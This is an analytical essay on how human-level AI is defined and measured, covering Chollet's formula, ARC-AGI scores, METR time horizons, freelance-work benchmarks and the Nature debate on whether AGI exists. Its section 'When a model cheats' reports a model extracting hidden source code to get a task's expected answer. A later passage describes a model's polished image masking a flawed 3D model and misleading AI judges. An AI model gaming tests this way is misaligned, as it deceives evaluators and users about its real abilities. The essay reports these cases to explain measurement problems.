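Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score especially well on their scale, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses. Chollet thinks this specialisation makes a single absolute scale a mistake. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but bad at finding the longest one, and they can hardly reason about shapes in four dimensions. He concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and that for now we can meaningfully assess only the range that matters to humans.

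This gives up the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted but did not fully achieve. Whoever picks the reference machine in their measure decides which environments count most. A list of human tasks is easier to debate than a choice of machine.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that require it to generalise. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

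intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Each of the last three terms is a fraction of the information in the shortest program that solves the task:

- **Priors** are the part of the solution that the system already has when it starts.
- **Experience** is the relevant information in its practice, counting only what is new to the system at each step.
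- **Generalization difficulty** is the part still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that handles every practice case.

Suppose two systems master a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. One starts with 20 of those bits, gets 30 from practice and has to work out the other 50. It scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other starts with 70, gets 20 from practice and has to work out only 10, so it scores 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. They end up equally skilled, but the first is nine times as intelligent by this measure. (The formal definition doesn't require the three parts to add up to the whole, as they do here.)

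Under this definition, a system with the complete solution built in scores zero, however useful it is. A medical AI that already had every skill a doctor needs would get no credit for them. That is reasonable for predicting how the system will cope with something new, but odd for judging whether it can treat patients. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for directing research, not that it is the one true definition.

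Chollet also trusts simplicity less than Legg and Hutter do. In his example, a system learns from two cases, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short rule, "true if the number is positive", fits both but fails on the next case, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both cases and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet takes this to show that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that the simplest rule discards. The example is correct, but it doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, who accept that simple rules sometimes fail and claim only that favouring them helps on average.

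Chollet's formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it either. For practical use, he designed a test that holds priors and experience roughly constant instead of measuring them.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

That test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which ARC Prize now calls ARC-AGI-1. It originally had 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids, with cells in up to ten colours. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the output grid for a new input, with the correct size and every cell right. In one puzzle, the rule is that a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. In another, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one.

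The puzzles assume only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or soon after:

- Objects hold together, persist and affect each other on contact.
- Some things act towards goals.
- Small quantities can be counted and compared.
- Space has basic properties such as symmetry, distance, and inside and outside.

Chollet's puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things, because people have to learn what those mean. The puzzles were mostly made by hand, since a developer could work out how a puzzle-generating program operated and then solve everything it produced.

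ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required deeper reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or treating a shape as a symbol. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, reports that people took about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version.

According to the same paper, the foundation then abandoned static puzzles because, once a model can reason a little, developers can have it invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could train the model on so many of the possible puzzles that even the hidden ones would need little adaptation.

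ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers considered two games too similar if one program that could play both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Only 25 of the games are public, and the hidden ones are harder and largely use different mechanics.

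Scoring depends on how many actions a player takes the first time it plays a game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the level's score is (*h*/*a*)². An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%, while one that takes fewer than the baseline gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1 to 5. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. The final score is the average over all games.

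### From hard to solved

AI systems scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), although *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner of the 2020 competition scored about 20%. Progress on the later versions was much faster. In the table below, the competition results and the March 2026 score come from *ARC-AGI-3*, and the o3 score comes from an Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The December 2025 scores come from ARC Prize's review of that year, and the July 2026 scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

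| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner, using program search | about 20% |
| | 2024 | Competition entry, using extra training during the test | 53.5% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
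| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the test. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto pointed out that GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% three months earlier. He extended the trend and expected AI systems to saturate the test by the end of the year, which they did by early September.

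### Learning, preparation or search

Some of the early difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 had little to do with slow learning. In July the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, whereas human players could remember theirs. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, compared with 7.8% in the official harness. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if developers had not made them for the test and every customer could use them.

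The visual format may also have hidden some ability. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games whose logic imitates that of public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although its preview version had scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is imperfect because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial and have no exact text equivalent. ARC Prize denies that perception was the obstacle, because a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The first result shows that the model could perceive that game well enough to carry out a good strategy, but not that it could find such a strategy as easily from a grid as from text.

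Extensive search explains some results better than others. In the 2025 preview competition, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen and tried as many promising ones as it could. On ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, Poetiq's system scored higher than Opus 4.5 but cost $30 per puzzle, nearly 14 times Opus 4.5's $2.20. The two systems used different underlying models, so the extra spending may not account for the whole difference in score. By July, according to Alberto, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded 90% at negligible cost.

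GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on the 55 games used for testing commercial models cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted and $5 for each one they completed. Spending more did not reliably improve Astra's score. In the harness that produced the 62.7% score, its low reasoning setting cost $38,000 and scored 17.5%, while the maximum setting cost $26,000.

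In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, so it did not win by trying everything. Any search that the model does internally before it acts does not affect the score. But the model needs an accurate picture of the rules to search usefully, and forming one from a few moves is much of what the test is meant to measure.

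The possibility that developers trained models for the format is harder to dismiss. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. ARC Prize believes that models have trained heavily on ARC-like puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. The colour references are good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, but they don't show how much that exposure affected its score.

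Similar doubts apply to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize attributed the model's 30.2% score to stronger reasoning. The Decoder compared that score with the model's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

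Such training would matter more under Chollet's definition than under most others, because his formula puts practice in the denominator. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a game, but not the text and games it trained on beforehand. Two models with the same score could therefore have needed very different amounts of experience, and by Chollet's formula they would not be equally intelligent. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn hidden games of this type in very few moves, but much weaker evidence of human-level efficiency in Chollet's sense, because nobody has compared its total preparation with a person's.

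### What saturation leaves open

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a system able to solve ARC as well as people could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it to the earlier hope that a champion-level chess program would reveal how people think. The comparison looks apt so far. By March 2026 models were doing well on the first two versions of ARC, yet *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI could automate work only in domains where the model already had enough knowledge and its answers could be checked exactly during training. The ARC Prize Foundation credits ARC-AGI-1 with detecting the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. That is a real success, but detecting a new ability is easier than showing that it extends to most of what people can learn.

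With the third version, ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually finishes in about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected that machines might finish the games but would need many more actions than people. Counting actions still helps identify brute-force programs, but it now does little to distinguish the best models from human players.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra saturated it. Critics could fairly complain that a series which replaces every solved test can never show that AGI has been achieved. ARC Prize answers that it is measuring a remaining gap between AI and people, which shifts as AI improves. That answer is consistent as long as designers can still find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and machines do not.

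The foundation's plans may not meet this condition. It is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Most people could learn a set of games in a 90-minute session, but they could not improve an AI system or make an important discovery in that time. A machine's failure at either would therefore not show that it learns less efficiently than an ordinary person.

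## The view that human level means doing human work

People who define human level by work care little how much training a machine needed to do a job, just as an employer has little reason to care how much training an accountant needed. By this standard, a model that trained on a million tax returns and now prepares them correctly is doing the job, even though such heavy preparation would spoil a test of learning efficiency.

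One argument for this view is that people outside AI research ask about AGI because wages, company profits and tax revenues will depend on what machines can do in place of paid workers, regardless of how the machines would score on a test of induction. Work is also easier to check than intelligence, since clients accept or reject it every day without a theory of the mind or a list of faculties. Finally, testers who give a machine a fair sample of real jobs observe its performance at work directly, while those who use a cognitive profile still have to show that the profile predicts that performance.

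### Definitions based on work

Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in early AI, proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's test with an "employment test" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*), in which programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress towards human level would then be the fraction of those jobs that machines could perform. Nilsson's lecture slides list sample occupations including computer programmer, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so he had physical work in mind as well as office work.

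OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems". In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to forecast two more demanding milestones, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour.

| Definition | Work covered | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Jobs that people ordinarily do | Able to do the job; the result is a fraction |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, with high autonomy |
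| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers, without help |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better and more cheaply than human workers, without help |

The charter leaves open whether "most" means most jobs, hours or wages. It also sets no limit on cost, so a system that outperformed an accountant but cost ten times the accountant's salary would qualify.

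Because of price, robots could show substantial progress in physical work under Nilsson's test but would show almost none under the survey's definitions. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can do three quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

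### How wording moves the date

The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, attribute the difference to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, under the direction of human researchers.) That explanation doesn't fit the questionnaire, which told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones.

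Changing the wording of the question moved the forecast date by 69 years. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile if taken literally, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Perhaps "task" made respondents think of short, well-defined exercises, while "occupation" made them think of everything a surgeon or a site manager does in a year.

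The dates also change between surveys. In the previous survey, a year earlier, they were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues add that framing a question about the same milestone differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. As of early 2026, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large survey of experts, while prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put AGI in the 2030s under their own definitions. All these forecasts have moved earlier, which is better evidence of how opinion is changing than any single date is of when AGI will arrive.

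### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Forecasts cannot show how much work machines can do now. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has made the best-known attempt to measure this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

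METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

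Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings. Over that range, the natural logarithm of the odds of success falls from 1.386 (odds of four to one) to 0 (even odds). That is a slope of about 0.405 per doubling, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles.

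By this curve, the model has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, which is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon (log-odds of 2.27 × 0.405 = 0.92). It has a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task, which is 0.73 doublings longer than the horizon (log-odds of −0.73 × 0.405 = −0.30).

These percentages are less certain than they look. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for the 289 minutes that runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is not an independent check, because two parameters determine the whole curve, and better results on long tasks can lower that horizon. The curve is even less reliable at high success rates. Extending it to 98% success would give a horizon of about 22 seconds, but METR has far too few tasks to measure that point.

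The choice of curve can also give a better model a shorter horizon. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

The trend over several years is more reliable than any single estimate, because it covers tasks that take from seconds to many hours. In the original paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, and METR (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals.

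### When a model cheats

By mid-2026 even the larger set of tasks was nearly too easy to measure the leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a further problem because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

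METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways. Counting cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

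An employer would prefer the standard method, since a worker who copies the answer key has not done the job. But a model that cheats on a task might still have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids this problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

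### From software tasks to other work

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, and the model may finish them several times faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace someone for a working day. A model also does not have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

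Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of them involve scarce resources, penalties for mistakes or dealing with others. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a model that can do longer software tasks can take on more of a programmer's work. But his objection does show that a model's horizon is not the length of job it can take over.

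In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds much shorter horizons on real work, and reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. However, staff choose which tasks to hand over, and if they hand over harder work as models improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. The short internal horizons are therefore better evidence for his argument than their slow growth.

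### Tests on paid projects

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed for money, rather than invented tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

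An AI system gets the same brief and input files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best system at the launch in October 2025 scored 2.5%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The evaluators could test Fable 5 on only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to it. If it had failed all the others, it would still have scored 14.6%.

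As a rough comparison, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on METR's measure would imply about an even chance of completing a software task as long as the median freelance project, but its automation rate on the freelance projects was 4.17%. Much of the difference probably arises because many of the projects require visual judgment and specialised graphical software, and the result has to match a professional's, whereas METR's tasks only have to pass an automatic check.

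The evaluators also tried using AI judges, which gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, while the 3D model remained flawed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws. This weakens the claim that work is easy to check, because checking it can take the same skills as doing it.

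The index also covers only part of freelance work. It leaves out physical labour, projects that require direct contact with clients and those whose results take a long time to evaluate. Its score counts projects equally, so a system that completed only the shorter ones would automate a smaller share of the hours than of the projects.

Another benchmark, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), selects work by its value to AI companies' customers. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. Kan and colleagues argue that anyone tracking the most advanced models should not sample tasks by their share of the economy, because early revenue will come from a few lucrative fields. That may be right for investors, but a benchmark limited to such fields is a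 poor test of OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work.

Neither headline score measures whether the machine is cheaper than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. METR tried the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so even the best was cheaper than a person only for small improvements. METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

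### A definition in a contract

For several years, a work-based definition of AGI also had financial consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies therefore needed a way to decide when that had happened, and the charter's wording did not provide one.

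According to a 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold is easier to apply than the charter, but it measures the ability to generate profit rather than general capability. A narrow product with enough customers could pass it, and price competition could keep a general system from ever making enough profit to show that it meets the threshold.

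In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several rights depended on the outcome:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
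- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, although its rights to models and products would continue through 2032, even for models developed after AGI.

The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI. It did not make the definition any clearer, and the announcement did not say what evidence the experts would consider.

The clause no longer appears to apply. OpenAI (2026) said that under an amended agreement of 27 April 2026, its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence for models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison infers that AGI no longer has any contractual effect. That is not certain, because the announcement doesn't mention AGI or the rights to research methods, but at least the payments no longer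 depend on AGI. OpenAI's president said in September that he believed the company had reached AGI, but his statement did not end the payments.

### Jobs, tasks and generality

A test of separate tasks can overstate how much of a job a machine can do. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks are often connected, involve other people and have goals that change along the way. Suppose a project has ten steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes the project only about 35% of the time. A person who checks each step can prevent these failures, but then the system is assisting a worker rather than replacing one.

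Tests of whole jobs would answer this objection, but they would be slow and expensive. Evidence that machines had actually replaced workers would be more direct. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that claims based on economic definitions remain undecided without such evidence. But employment figures reflect prices, regulation and customers' preferences as well as machines' ability, so a lack of replacement doesn't show that machines can't do the work.

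The human work that machines are measured against also changes. As machines make some kinds of work cheap, people spend their money on other things, and the work that remains valuable is often what machines still can't do. In 1800 most of the world's workers farmed. Machines now do much of the ploughing, reaping and threshing, and do it better than people, but people don't regard combine harvesters as a step towards AGI. A definition can avoid this problem by fixing the list of jobs at a certain date, but it then measures how much of an old economy machines can run, which may matter less as the economy changes.

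The farming example also shows that machines can replace much labour without being general. A thousand specialised programs, each trained for one occupation, could together score well on the employment test even if none could do another's job. The charter's plural "systems" does not clearly exclude this. The distinction may hardly matter to someone concerned with wages, but it matters for predicting what will happen when a new kind of job appears.

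Requiring one system to do all the work would exclude the collection of specialists, but it would set a standard that no individual person meets. A good programmer usually cannot wire a house or examine a bank's accounts. But most people can learn a new job, given time and instruction. Nilsson recognised this, and wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special system for each. A test based on this idea would give one system an unfamiliar job and compare how long the system and a new employee took to become competent.

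## The view that human-level general intelligence already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, argue that AGI is already here by the standard applied to people, who are considered generally intelligent even though no individual can do every job. The commentary appeared in Nature seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It drew many replies, which are often more precise about the question than the corporate announcements that followed in September.

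### The argument in Nature

Chen and colleagues start with a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They loosen it to require enough breadth, or abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and enough depth, or strong performance within those domains. They use clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't, to indicate roughly how much is enough. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

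In an article for their university, Johnson lists four things that they do not require:

- **Perfection.** Even experts have gaps in their own fields.
- **Universality.** No person can do every cognitive task.
- **Human likeness.** The human brain is only one possible design for a thinking system.
- **Superintelligence.** A system can be generally intelligent without surpassing people.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people would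 reach the third.

They get from this evidence to their conclusion by an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Nobody can look inside other people's heads to check, so we infer their intelligence from what they say and do.
3. The best models say and do things that would be more than enough evidence of general intelligence in a person.
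4. General intelligence is therefore the best explanation in the models' case too, unless some relevant difference blocks the inference.

The four exclusions are mostly convincing, because a critic who demands perfection or universal mastery has to explain why that demand doesn't also rule out people. The tiers are less convincing because they assume that tasks get harder in the same order for machines as for people. Someone who can win an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember what happened last week and notice that a drawing is unfinished, but a model with uneven abilities may not be able to do those things.

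Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the article, completed 4.17% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. That result is hard to reconcile with "almost all cognitive tasks". It is easier to reconcile with the looser definition, because few people can both design a building and edit a video, and most adults would also fail most of the projects.

### Body, agency, memory and learning

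Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Their reply appears in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

The Hawking example works less well against a developmental version of the objection. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that abstract reasoning grows out of touch, movement and shared attention in infancy, all of which Hawking had. But that describes how people learn to reason, and a machine might learn differently. If models lack something that only bodily experience provides, testers should be able to find tasks that reveal the gap.

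Daniel Story raises a harder problem in the Daily Nous discussion. Chen and colleagues reject the demand for motor skills as anthropocentric, yet their opening definition measures a system against what humans can do. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, the alien on the radio fails part of the definition. They could say motor control isn't cognitive, but they would need a reason other than that models can't do it.

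On agency, Chen and colleagues concede that models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, another participant in the discussion, considers this reasoning much too hasty, because general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in novel situations and pursuing them adaptively.

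The oracle example shows that intelligence doesn't require initiative. An employee who works only on assigned tasks may still be brilliant. But carrying out a long assignment requires setting intermediate goals and changing plans when something goes wrong. People use this ability constantly, while an oracle that answers one question at a time never has to. The comparison therefore can't show that models have this ability or can do without it, so the relevant evidence is how they perform on long tasks.

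Memory raises a similar difficulty, because a model without added memory tools keeps nothing once a conversation ends. GPT-5 therefore scored zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. David Duffy compares this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and says such deficits don't rule out general intelligence. He is right that people with severe amnesia can reason, converse and use what they learned before their illness, but they can't do most jobs or get to know a new colleague. A system without lasting memory could therefore meet the looser definition of general intelligence, but it would fall short of doing almost everything a person can do.

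Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that models learn inefficiently, needing vast amounts of data where a child needs a few examples. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both players took up an unfamiliar game, the faster learner would probably be well ahead within months. Chollet's definition of intelligence is meant to capture that difference. Learning new things is also one of the cognitive tasks that people can do, so slow learning must be relevant to the definition of general intelligence.

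A better reply would separate pretraining from use, because a trained model can learn some new tasks from a few examples. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of this. That evidence did not exist in February and covers only one kind of task, but it answers the objection more directly than the example of the chess master does.

### Whether the same behavior is the same evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behavior. He points out on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could, in principle, give a suitable reply to anything a person typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Intelligence must therefore involve more than producing the right behavior.

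Such a table could never exist. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10^1,477 possible texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because his point is conceptual. He is right if behavior is meant to define intelligence, but Chen and colleagues mainly use behavior as evidence of it. A table that cannot exist cannot explain an actual machine's behavior, so it does not weaken that evidence.

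His other, more damaging argument is that an inference to the best explanation has to consider everything known, including how the behavior came about. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more carefully if they learn that many people have been making convincing fakes.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the candidates for an exam, whether people or models, reason well, and all of those pass. If a person who reasons badly has a 1% chance of passing, a pass raises the probability that a person reasons well from 50% to 99%. If a model that reasons badly has a 50% chance of passing because it trained on thousands of similar papers, a pass raises the probability only to 67%. If unfamiliar questions cut that model's chance of passing to 5%, the probability rises to 95%. A model's success on a familiar exam is therefore weaker evidence than a person's, but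 examiners can make up much of the difference by using unfamiliar questions.

Vannacci (2026) claims in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, that people and language models differ in kind. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes and compare their outputs. Vannacci replies that only people are black boxes. We get the concept of intelligence from people and have no other explanation for their behavior. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by predicting tokens. He thinks this mechanism explains the models' behavior well enough without appealing to understanding or intelligence. To establish that a system is AGI, he would want evidence of behavior that its known mechanism cannot fully explain.

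The asymmetry is real, but Vannacci's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Knowing that a model predicts tokens does not explain why it solves one problem and fails the next. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors in San Diego, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Even a complete account would not by itself rule out intelligence. If neuroscientists could explain every human sentence in terms of neurons, people would still be reasoning. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but by his test, engineers could never recognise it in a machine they fully understood, whatever the machine could do.

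Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects both the definition and the inference. He makes three complaints about the definition:

- It is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually those that require intelligence.
- It is too broad, because a good imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. A miner can't prove that he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, since pyrite is yellow too.
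- It lists things that intelligent beings can do, such as mathematics and science, instead of saying what intelligence is. For Feser, it is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another.

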